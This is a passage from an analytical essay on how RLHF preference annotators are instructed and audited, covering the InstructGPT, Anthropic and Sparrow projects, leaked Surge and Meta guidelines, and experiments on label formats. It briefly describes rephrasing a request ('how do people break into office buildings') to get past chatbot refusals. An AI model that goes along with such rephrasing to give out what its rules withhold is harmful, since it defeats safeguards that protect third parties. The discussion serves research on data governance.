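Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had earlier proposed a simpler division. Annotators either apply one belief set out in the guidelines, which is prescriptive annotation, or give their own views, which is descriptive annotation. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues urge dataset creators to pick one, because otherwise the data captures neither a clear range of views nor a consistent policy. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, examine later work that, like descriptive annotation, treats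 disagreement as information.

Prescriptive annotation looks a lot like extension, but the rule annotators follow need not be the designers' own. Annotators could apply a national broadcasting code or principles that a citizens' assembly wrote. The designers could then no longer overrule a label just because they disliked it.

Descriptive annotation covers two of Coyne's roles. A company could ask the same representative group the same question either to learn what people think or to let them decide. The annotators might not notice the difference, which would appear only afterwards, in whether the company followed an answer it disliked.

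Factual evidence fits neither category well. A pharmacist who checks a dosage in a chatbot's answer isn't applying the company's policy, and her verdict isn't one of several valid opinions. Röttger and colleagues developed their scheme for subjective tasks, though they consider it applicable to all annotation. Coyne's scheme is more useful for preference data, where the better-written answer may be wrong about a dose.

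### Three published projects

Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT at OpenAI, were unusually direct about their aims: "[W]e are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Their reason was that they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne therefore classes the project as extension. But in the same passage, Ouyang and colleagues also name the annotators, who produced the labels, and OpenAI's customers, who supplied the prompts, and they don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. Elsewhere, they say they looked for annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which sounds more like evidence about communities.

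In early work at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training technique without defining "helpful" and "harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret these words "as they see fit", and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne classes this as evidence. But the crowd was small, since at one stage about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data.

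These annotators had less freedom than the quotation suggests. In detailed instructions, Anthropic told them that the assistant should be polite, should refuse highly inappropriate requests and should never be rewarded for making up facts. The team discussed hard cases with a select group on Slack. It didn't filter annotators by their agreement with staff, partly because open-ended conversations and changing models made the usual comparison with staff labels hard to apply. The lack of filtering is therefore weak evidence of whose judgement the team wanted.

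Bai and colleagues agreed that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a preference dataset under a governance structure that gave more of society a say. Such a dataset would come closer to having authority than anything they produced themselves.

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that could support its answers with web searches, relied on 23 written rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on offering financial advice. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how an annotator received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it and then reported whether it had. In a separate task, annotators picked the best of several responses.

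Coyne classifies Sparrow as evidence too, because the rule questions seem to ask annotators to detect something objective. Extension seems a better fit, because DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, with help from published research and an in-house legal expert. Annotators also began with practice tasks for which the researchers had supplied the correct answers. Whether a response gives financial advice may be close to a factual question, but DeepMind decided what counted as financial advice.

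Glaese and colleagues hoped that users and affected groups would eventually help write such rules. Annotators would then extend the judgement of those groups instead of DeepMind's. Annotators had no such rule for the other task, picking the best response, and their role in it is harder to identify.

### Three ways to get the roles wrong

Coyne describes three failures that can occur together. One is self-defeat, in which one part of the process undermines another. For example, a company might recruit people with varied ideas of harm and then average their answers, which removes the variety. Coyne finds minor cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech for different groups, although its project was mainly extension. Anthropic otherwise left its annotators to think for themselves, but its Slack discussions mixed the researchers' judgement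 into theirs.

The charge against OpenAI may be too harsh. Coyne accepts that designers can themselves want to follow an outside standard, and that they should then hire people who are good at following it. OpenAI's researchers may well have wanted the model to avoid what various groups find offensive.

Fragmentation happens when the instructions don't specify the role and each annotator assumes a different one. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One person could read this as a question about OpenAI's policy and another as a question about community standards. The word "helpful" is also ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator can apply their own reading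 consistently, so asking them again won't reveal the problem.

Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Sparrow offers some support, since annotators agreed more about whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules than about whether it broke a general rule against harm. But specific rules may also be easier to apply, which could explain the same result.

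Misattribution means describing the process as something it isn't. Suppose a company announces that a representative public panel decides how its chatbot handles religion, but removes panellists who often disagree with its staff. If the chatbot then causes harm, the company can blame the panel, even though its own staff kept control. Coyne considers this failure particularly serious because responsibility appears to have moved when most of it hasn't.

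### A joke that offends 40 people in 100

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a religion, and 40 of the 100 people who read it find it offensive. The correct label depends on whose judgement the annotator is asked to express.

Under extension, the correct label is whatever the company's policy implies. If the policy allows jokes about religious customs but not about believers, and this joke is about a custom, the label is "acceptable", even if all 100 people took offence. If annotators split 60 to 40 after reading the policy, either many of them misapplied it or it doesn't cover the case. The company should find out which before it uses the labels.

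Evidence about facts requires an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and offensiveness may not have one. Suppose that it does, that each person judges independently with the same chance p of being right, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds that the majority is right are then:

odds = (p / (1 − p))^(60 − 40)

If p, each judge's chance of being right, is 0.6, the odds are about 3,300 to 1, and the label "not offensive" is nearly certain. If p is 0.51, the odds are only about 2.2 to 1. The same vote can therefore be overwhelming or weak evidence, depending on how accurate the judges are. If members of the religion can see a slur that others miss, the judges are not equally accurate, as the calculation assumes, and counting votes is misleading. Coyne makes a similar point about harms that only people in the right position can anticipate.

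If the labels are meant to show a community's views, the label here is 40%. If the 100 people are a random sample, the true share probably lies between about 30% and 50%. A majority vote would record only "not offensive" and lose the 40%. The question also has to ask for each annotator's own reaction. If the company instead asked whether most people would find the joke offensive, nearly all well-informed annotators would answer no, including many of the 40 who took offence.

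Under authority, the question is whether the chatbot should be able to tell the joke, and the 40 people haven't yet answered it. Some of them may want to allow the joke even though it offends them, and some of the other 60 may want to forbid it. If the vote on that question were also 60 to 40 in favour, a simple majority rule would allow the joke, while a rule that lets one-third of the panel block a response would forbid it. The company would have to choose the rule before seeing the votes, and then follow the result.

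### The case for declaring a role first

These examples suggest that a standard should begin by asking what the labels are for. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The right choice of annotators, wording, validation and aggregation depends on the role.
2. One project often judges several dimensions, such as accuracy, tone and offensiveness, which may call for different roles.
3. An outsider can't reliably infer the role from the data or the published method.
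4. An auditor who doesn't know the role can't tell whether those four choices were good ones.
5. A standard should therefore require a declared role for each dimension before it regulates those choices.

The first premise holds for the choices in Coyne's table, but not for everything a standard might cover. A rule that each label carry the guidelines' version number makes sense under every role, as does a rule on pay, so a standard can include such rules without waiting for a declaration.

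The second premise is harder to apply. Coyne recommends extension for tone, because the product is the company's own, and factual evidence for drug doses. Offensiveness calls for evidence about community views, and political controversy calls for authority. But most preference labels record a single overall choice, so the company can't give accuracy one role and tone another. It would have to ask separate questions, which costs more, or declare one role for the overall choice.

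Glaese and colleagues mention that separate questions let a company change the weight of each rule later without collecting new labels. Someone still has to set the weights, and Coyne concedes that this decision needs its own role.

Sparrow supports the third premise, because careful readers can disagree about its role even with a long published account. InstructGPT's team stated its aim, but its account shows why a sentence about "our preferences" may not be enough.

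In Anthropic's early work, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. If the crowdworkers were meant to apply the researchers' judgement, that would be a poor result, because they often failed to judge as the researchers would. If they were meant to provide evidence of their own judgement, it might be acceptable, because they could be supplying judgements that the researchers lacked. An auditor who had only the percentage couldn't tell which interpretation was right.

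The argument therefore supports the somewhat narrower conclusion that the declaration should come before any rules on selection, wording, validation and aggregation. The evidence is indirect. Coyne's case is philosophical, and the experiments concern hate speech, pets and similar material rather than comparisons of chatbot answers. None of the experiments tested whether a declared role leads to better preference data.

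A workable requirement might read: "Before collecting labels, the organisation shall state, for each dimension that annotators judge, whether the labels apply its policy, provide evidence about a fact or the views of a named population, or serve as the final decision." An auditor could check that the statement predates the first label and is consistent with the question shown to annotators and the rules for removing them.

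The standard probably shouldn't dictate which role belongs to which dimension. Coyne's example of political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns it to authority despite accepting that the election question has a factual answer. A company could reasonably treat it as a question of accuracy, and declaring that choice would at least let outsiders see and criticise it.

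### Objections to a declaration

Designers often want a mixture of extension, evidence and authority. Coyne rules out combining extension with authority, because annotators can't decide independently if designers select them for agreement and overrule them when they deviate. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury, whose verdict counts both because it tends to find the truth and because of how the court chose its members. Extension and evidence usually conflict, unless the designers aim to follow an outside standard, in which case a declaration could name that standard. A declaration could also describe work done in stages, such as a public panel writing rules that annotators then apply. A company that can't explain its mixture in a few sentences will probably have trouble explaining it to annotators too.

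A company could also claim authority for its annotators just because it sounds democratic, so the claim should carry obligations. The standard could require the company to publish the voting rule in advance and record every decision that it didn't follow. A company might then declare extension for everything, since that has the fewest requirements. This would still be useful, because the company would be accepting responsibility for the judgements and could no longer present them as the public's.

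The most practical worry is that annotators will ignore the declaration. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows that this can happen. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| What the group received | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
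| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% |

Annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave personal views, and the posts that caused disagreement within each group didn't differ systematically. The annotators with the short definition had apparently relied on their own opinions, although they were asked to apply criteria. The prescriptive question worked when annotators had detailed guidelines. A declaration of extension therefore needs guidelines detailed enough to follow, and it can't be expected to change the labels if it appears only in a document that annotators never see.

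Assigning annotators a role doesn't help when they have no real view to report. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Even if a company declared that such ratings represent the public's views and chose its annotators accordingly, many verdicts would still depend on whether it kept the inconsistent annotators.

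## What annotators are told to do

Annotators learn what a laboratory wants mainly from its written guidelines, which most companies keep private. The few public sets vary widely in length and in how much they leave to the annotator's judgment.

Lambert's very short *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful" and let annotators skip topics they didn't know. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use memory, participants likewise chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions didn't present personalised answers as better. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had six annotators compare answers to coding prompts and pick the one that better suited a described user, with instructions that correctness was not the criterion. A label from that study may therefore favour buggy code, and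 anyone who found the labels without the instructions would probably misread them.

### InstructGPT's order of priorities

OpenAI published the instructions that InstructGPT's annotators used in the final evaluations of the model. They define three criteria:

- A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble.
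- A truthful output contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the premise. "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer.
- A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions.

Annotators are told to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on most tasks. They rank the more helpful output higher only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or loan applications. If two outputs are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, they give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user. If the task doesn't make clear which one that is, they mark a tie. In borderline cases, they ask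 themselves which output they would rather receive as a customer being helped by an assistant.

Suppose a user wants a summary of an article about heat pumps. Output A covers every point but gets one date wrong, while output B is accurate but leaves out half the article. A wins if it is much more helpful and the wrong date is a slight error, but B wins if the article is about drug doses instead. Two annotators who know the rule can still give opposite labels because they disagree about whether A is "much" more helpful or just more helpful. The rule narrows the disagreement to a few words of degree, such as "much" and "slight", but annotators need examples of what those words mean.

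The closing question also conflicts somewhat with the rest. A landlord who asks for a threatening letter to a tenant would rather receive one, so an annotator who imagines being the user will tend to favour helpfulness, although the main rule puts harmlessness first. The instructions explain "end user" as the people the task will affect most, which here might be the tenant, and an annotator who misses this will apply a different rule.

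A separate set of instructions, on toxic text, gives a scale from 0 to 2 for both toxicity and continuity, but then defines continuity on a scale from 1 to 7. A trial with a few annotators would probably have caught this mistake.

### Two versions in one project

OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluations. It also amended instructions that proved confusing and changed some of the fields that annotators filled in, so not every prompt has a value for every field.

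Testing a model against stricter priorities than it was trained on can be reasonable. The trouble starts when someone pools labels from both versions. Take the comparisons where the order matters, so that the old version favours A and the new one favours B, and assume that every annotator follows the instructions perfectly. If a share w of the labels comes from the old version, the Bradley–Terry model fits them best with this gap between the scores:

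rA − rB = ln(w / (1 − w))

If half the labels come from each version of the instructions, the reward gap is zero. The reward model then scores the two responses as equally good, although under each version one response was clearly better. If 80% of the labels come from the old version, the gap is ln 4, about 1.39, and the model still predicts an 80% preference for A after the company has abandoned the policy that favored A.

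Pooling the labels also lowers agreement. Labels within each version agree 100% of the time, but two labels drawn at random from the pool agree with probability w² + (1 − w)², which is 50% in the first case and 68% in the second. A laboratory that saw only the pooled figure might retrain annotators who had done nothing wrong. If each label had a version number, the laboratory could separate the two groups in minutes.

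### HelpSteer3-Preference's manual

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, along with its step-by-step guidelines. Annotators first decide whether to skip the task. They then rate each response on five axes, compare the two responses and explain their choice in writing.

Annotators flag and skip tasks that involve, among other things, personal information, requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, unsafe content, material that may be copyrighted, or events after July 2024. They do this whatever the user's stated purpose, even if a novelist asks how a character would build a bomb. As a result, the dataset has no labels on whether a cautious answer to a medical question is better than a frank one, and a reward model has to learn this from another source. Someone who saw only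 the finished comparisons couldn't tell whether such questions were rare or had been skipped.

The five axes are correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. Annotators compare responses first on overall helpfulness, which largely determines the strength of the preference, then on correctness, and then on clarity. Length and complexity count directly only when the responses are otherwise tied.

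In one worked example, the user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. Response 2 gets the date and city right but wrongly names England. Annotators should prefer Response 1 because the user mainly wanted to know the winner. This example is far more instructive than the Chinese standard's example about Beijing and Nanjing, because even a careful annotator could have chosen wrongly by counting errors.

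Other rules are easy to check by computer. "Slightly better" requires a difference of at most one point in overall helpfulness, and "much better" requires at least two, so an auditor with the ratings could find every label that breaks this rule. When responses are tied, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one. This rule reflects the company's own preference, but an analyst who hadn't read the guidelines might mistake it for a finding about what people like.

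Annotators justify each preference in 10 to 50 words. They may use a search engine, but the guidelines prohibit copying text from an AI system. Nobody can reliably enforce this by reading the justifications, so an auditor would have to check the vendors' preventive measures. Annotators are also told to avoid phrases such as "I think that", which makes the text uniform but also makes a personal preference read like a finding.

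### What OpenAI's public rules leave open

In the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the text as guidelines for RLHF. It had not yet used the text this way, although it had based parts of the draft on its existing RLHF documentation. The draft explains that general aims, such as assisting the user and benefiting humanity, are not enough for this work because they "only provide a partial order on preferences", which means that they rank some pairs of responses and leave others open. Rules and default behaviours settle more of the open cases.

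Two years later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as the people the Spec should help, but not annotators. It also says the Spec doesn't include "every internal policy distinction". Outsiders can't tell whether annotators work from the Spec, a longer internal text or something else.

Annotation guidelines could copy two features of the Spec. Its examples usually pair a good response with a bad one on a prompt near a boundary. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the good response starts on the plan, and the bad one first asks for an ethical justification. OpenAI also keeps a public archive of every version released since February 2025.

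### Guidelines that leaked in 2025

Several private documents became public in 2025, mostly because vendors had left them in open online folders. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document called "Updated Safety Guidance" from Surge AI, a vendor whose clients include Google and OpenAI. According to the document's introduction, most of the changes let chatbots do more than before. The document says that annotators who mark something as unsafe but personally think it is fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". This guidance encourages annotators to use their own opinion as a check on the company's rules, which makes it unclear whether a label expresses the annotator's judgement or the company's.

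The document relies heavily on pairs of similar prompts. A chatbot should refuse to explain "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. It should refuse to write an essay about gay people pushing an agenda, but it may tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. The document forbids all medical advice and classifies claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety".

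Surge took the document offline and told Inc. that it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". It was last updated on 16 July 2024, a year before the article, and its introduction is addressed to data workers, though part of the text may well have been older. A record of which projects used which version would have settled whether Surge's description was accurate.

A second Surge document listed websites that annotators working on Anthropic's models could use, including those of Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and websites they could not use, including *The New York Times* and Reddit. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the document was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s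 AI* quotes Anthropic's reply that the vendor made the list "without our involvement" and that Anthropic had not known about it. If so, Surge gave annotators an instruction that could affect their work, and Anthropic could not have disclosed it.

Meta's case was the most serious. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025) carries a Reuters report on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and included a sample answer to an eight-year-old. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples and notes Reuters asked about were "erroneous and inconsistent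 with our policies" and had been removed after the inquiry. It declined to share the new version.

Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz called this "an operational document", which contract trainers consulted to see which outputs were acceptable (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*). If Meta did have a policy against such conversations, annotators with this document had an example that permitted what the policy banned. Many would probably follow the example because it is more specific, so examples need the same approval as rules.

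The Meta rules also set a minimum. According to the document, an acceptable response is not necessarily an ideal one. This minimum helps an annotator accept or reject a single response, but it doesn't help them choose between two acceptable ones.

Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Business Insider later obtained the revised guidelines. They bar content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse, according to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025). They also bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. Labels from before and after this change can directly contradict each other, so Meta would need to know which version of the guidelines applied to each label.

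### How wording and examples change the labels

The best evidence that detailed guidelines matter is still Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful posts. Other research shows how guidelines themselves can be flawed.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test items after reading instructions with sample items. The samples often shared a pattern, and the crowdworkers reproduced it, so items that fit the pattern were over-represented. As a result, scores on these datasets overstated the models' ability, and the models had trouble with items that didn't fit the pattern.

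Those crowdworkers wrote text, so the finding applies directly where annotators write prompts, as some did for InstructGPT. Preference annotators mostly choose between texts, and for that task the finding only suggests a possible problem. If the longer response wins in every worked example, annotators may conclude that the company wants longer responses. Drafters can avoid this with little effort by checking whether the winning responses in their examples share an irrelevant feature.

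Wang and colleagues offer some evidence from real comparisons. Their guidelines for programming tasks asked annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments. Annotators mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their justifications for programming tasks, against 31.3% for general tasks, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the guidelines. The programming justifications were also about 8% longer, which makes any given word more likely to appear, but the share mentioning length or detail was about 21% higher. However, programming tasks may raise more questions about detail whatever the guidelines say, and nobody tried the same tasks without the extra instruction.

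In the same dataset, annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly gave clear preferences, while those from another, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to judge more strongly. They also point out that Translated's prompts, which were in languages other than English, may have been easier. Because training may influence judgments as well as the written guidelines, an archive of guidelines should include the vendors' training material.

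Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, study what happens when guidelines don't rank their principles. They define discretion as the room annotators have to decide which response is better under those principles. In their example, a user feels tired and can't concentrate. One response asks about the symptoms, and another refers the user to a doctor and says the doctor will surely help. Accuracy favours the first response, while referring people to experts and reducing anxiety favour the second.

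Suppose a third of the annotators rank each of the three principles highest, and each annotator follows their top principle. One-third will then choose the first response and two-thirds the second. No one has been careless, and more training in the three principles wouldn't change the result. The company could remove the disagreement by deciding on a ranking and stating it, but that wouldn't show which response is better for tired people.

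Buyl and colleagues then measured discretion in two existing datasets, including the one from Anthropic's early work, by comparing annotators' choices with the response that each principle favoured. They concluded that annotators had too much discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily, choosing against the principles. "Arbitrarily" may be unfair to Anthropic's crowdworkers, since the company had mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Some may also have followed a sensible principle that wasn't on the researchers' list. The method is more useful for auditing whether annotators' choices match a company's declared priorities.

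None of these studies randomly assigned annotators to different guidelines for the same chatbot comparisons. A laboratory could do this with a few hundred extra labels, and it would be the most direct test of whether a particular rule changes the labels annotators give.

### Clauses an auditor could check

The table lists seven requirements that follow from these cases. Together they cover every instruction annotators receive, whether from the laboratory or the vendor.

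| The organisation shall | An auditor would |
|---|---|
| Define each criterion, and state which tasks to skip and which tools annotators may use | Compare the guidelines with this list |
| State which criterion wins when two conflict, with any exceptions | Pick pairs of criteria and look for the rule |
| Give a borderline example for each pair of criteria that can conflict, with the expected label and the reason | Check that the label follows from the ranking |
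| Log every change with its date, reason and approver | Compare successive versions and look for unlogged changes |
| Record the version number on each label | Sample labels and compare their dates with the archive |
| Keep every answer that interprets the guidelines, with its date and recipients | Sample messages to annotators and look for them in the record |
| Test annotators on unseen examples before they use a new version | Compare test dates with each annotator's first label under that version |

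The number of borderline examples stays manageable, since three criteria, as in InstructGPT, make three pairs, and five make ten. But the second and third requirements suit only labels that apply a company's policy. If the company wants annotators' own views, as Lambert did, ranking the criteria for them would defeat the purpose. The guidelines should then state that annotators set their own priorities, and the test should check only whether they understood the question.

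No set of rules can settle every case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that each comparison requires some interpretation, since a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't specify how to weigh it against another. This is a good reason to keep a record of the answers to annotators' questions, including those that researchers give in a group chat, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT. Each answer changes the guidelines for the annotators who read it, while the others keep following the old rule. OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution that needs case law. The recorded answers serve as case law for the guidelines, so annotators need access to them.

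The borderline examples can also help define a "significant" change, which the Chinese standard's retraining rule leaves undefined. A preference-data standard could count a change as significant if it alters the expected label on any example. InstructGPT's reversal of priorities would clearly qualify, while correcting a typing error would not. A company could get around this test by choosing examples whose expected labels rarely change, which is one reason to require an example for every pair of criteria.

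*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of scenarios that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. A similar set could test how well annotators follow their guidelines, and for new guidelines it would show the drafters where their wording fails. If most annotators miss the same question, the wording is more likely at fault than the annotators.

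### Who should see the guidelines

Meta removed the passages about children only after Reuters asked about them, which is a strong argument for publishing the guidelines. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, found the secrecy understandable but frustrating, because such documents are some of the best available evidence of how these systems can be expected to behave. Researchers who reuse a dataset also need its guidelines to know what the labels mean.

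The main objection to publishing the rules is that it helps people evade them. Anyone who reads Surge's document learns to ask how "people" break into offices, but users can find that trick by trial and error, so publishing it gives away little. Publishing precise limits on what a chatbot may reveal about weapons is riskier, because it would save a dangerous user much trial and error and perhaps show which details are worth asking for.

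Annotator instructions are also hard to keep secret. More than 6,400 annotators worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, and a document that thousands of temporary workers can open will probably leak eventually, as happened to Surge twice in one month. If publication were compulsory, however, companies could publish a bland summary and put the real rules in a private supplement.

Disclosure only to an auditor avoids most of these problems, but it might not have helped in Meta's case, where the document had all its approvals. If the passages contradicted Meta's policies, as the company says, an auditor who compared the two should have noticed. If the passages were the policy, an auditor who checked only for conformity would have had nothing to report, and a public reader would have had to raise the objection.

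A standard could require companies to publish some of their guidance for annotators and show all of it to an auditor. Companies would publish the definitions, the ranking of criteria, the kinds of task that annotators skip, and the date and subject of each change. The auditor would also see the examples on dangerous subjects, every old version, and the answers to annotators' questions. Test questions would stay private, because annotators could otherwise memorize them.

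The company could publish a cryptographic hash of each version on the day it takes effect, so that no one could later rewrite it without being detected. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single letter produces a different code. The hash reveals nothing useful about a long text, but it lets an auditor confirm years later that the archived version is the original. This would have been useful in August 2025, when the US senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every version of Meta's standards and announced that his subcommittee would find out who had approved them and how long they had applied. A company with a complete change log could answer those questions quickly.

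## How the question is asked, and whether the answers are stable

Two annotators who follow the same guidelines can give different labels if only one of them has a button for ties. A standard would therefore have to cover the form of the question as well as the guidelines. An auditor can inspect the form by opening a task, but finding out whether an annotator would give the same answer a second time takes more work.

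### Ties, strengths and other answer options

The task designer decides how many responses to show, which answers annotators can choose from, whether to ask about one criterion or several, where each response appears, and how long annotators may take. Most projects show two responses at a time, though InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine.

Designers disagree about whether to let annotators declare a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier NVIDIA dataset whose annotators had seven options. Six expressed a preference for one response at one of three strengths, and the seventh, "Neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The team left out a tie option because it wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. Several people judged each comparison, and in 22% of cases their preferences still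 averaged out to roughly zero, effectively a tie, so the team dropped those comparisons before training.

People differ in how readily they choose a tie when that option is available. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and the other picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they usually picked the same one.

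Allowing annotators to declare a tie can change the training target. Suppose 100 people compare two answers: 45 prefer A, 15 prefer the longer answer B, and 40 see no difference. If the 40 can declare a tie and the laboratory leaves ties out, the remaining labels favour A by three to one, a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.10. If the 40 must choose and they split evenly, A wins 65 to 35 and the gap shrinks to about 0.62. If all 40 choose B because they have no basis for choosing other than length, B wins 55 to 45.

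An annotator might choose "tie" because both answers are good, because both are useless, or because they can't judge. A laboratory that records these cases separately can merge them later, but it can't separate them if it records them all as "tie". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option that annotators can use without penalty.

For the same reason, it is worth recording how strong a preference is, even though Lambert notes that laboratories often discard this information before training. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with a loss that counts a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. The model's score on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. Another way of using preference strength brought no gain in the same setup, so the benefit depends on the method.

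Time limits have the least evidence behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure pushes annotators towards rules of thumb and suggest reviewing unusually fast answers, but they did not test a time limit.

### One screen or several

The clearest experiment on layout is *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of one task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. Each group covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three people judging each tweet.

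| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

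Annotators who checked all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for a second label found hate speech a quarter more often than those who applied both labels on one screen. Annotators who made two passes applied each label less often when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been tired by the second pass. They also suspect that the single screen is the most common design in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

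They then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on each set of labels and tested it on labels from all five groups. For offensive language, the version trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. The differences are modest, and because nobody knows which arrangement gives the right labels, a lower score shows only a poorer match with the test labels.

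HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators rated two responses on five axes each before comparing them. The tweet experiment suggests that a different order might have changed their preferences, but it doesn't show in which direction or by how much.

### Ratings against direct choices

A laboratory can ask annotators which of two responses is better, or it can ask them to score each response and work out the preference from the scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two methods on 500 pairs of responses. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 in one task, and chose the better response or "equal" in another. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

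That figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The two methods favoured opposite responses for 14.2% of pairs, while for 45.0% only one method produced a tie. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one annotator's direct choice matched the majority choice of three others, counting half a match when only one side chose "equal". The result was 62.7%. With the same scoring, ratings and direct choices would match about 63% of the time. Changing the format may therefore have caused no more disagreement than changing the annotator.

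Their comparison of models is more worrying, because a company could pick a different winner depending on how it asked for feedback. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its direct choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the picks against a reference model's answers. When people made direct choices, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the model trained on ratings was barely ahead, with a gain of 5 points against 4.3.

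The same person can give conflicting answers even in one sitting. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people chatted with four models side by side, without knowing which was which, then rated and ranked them. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials. Rating scales can also miss small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators gave both responses equal helpfulness scores in many pairs, but consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those pairs.

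### Position, length and confidence

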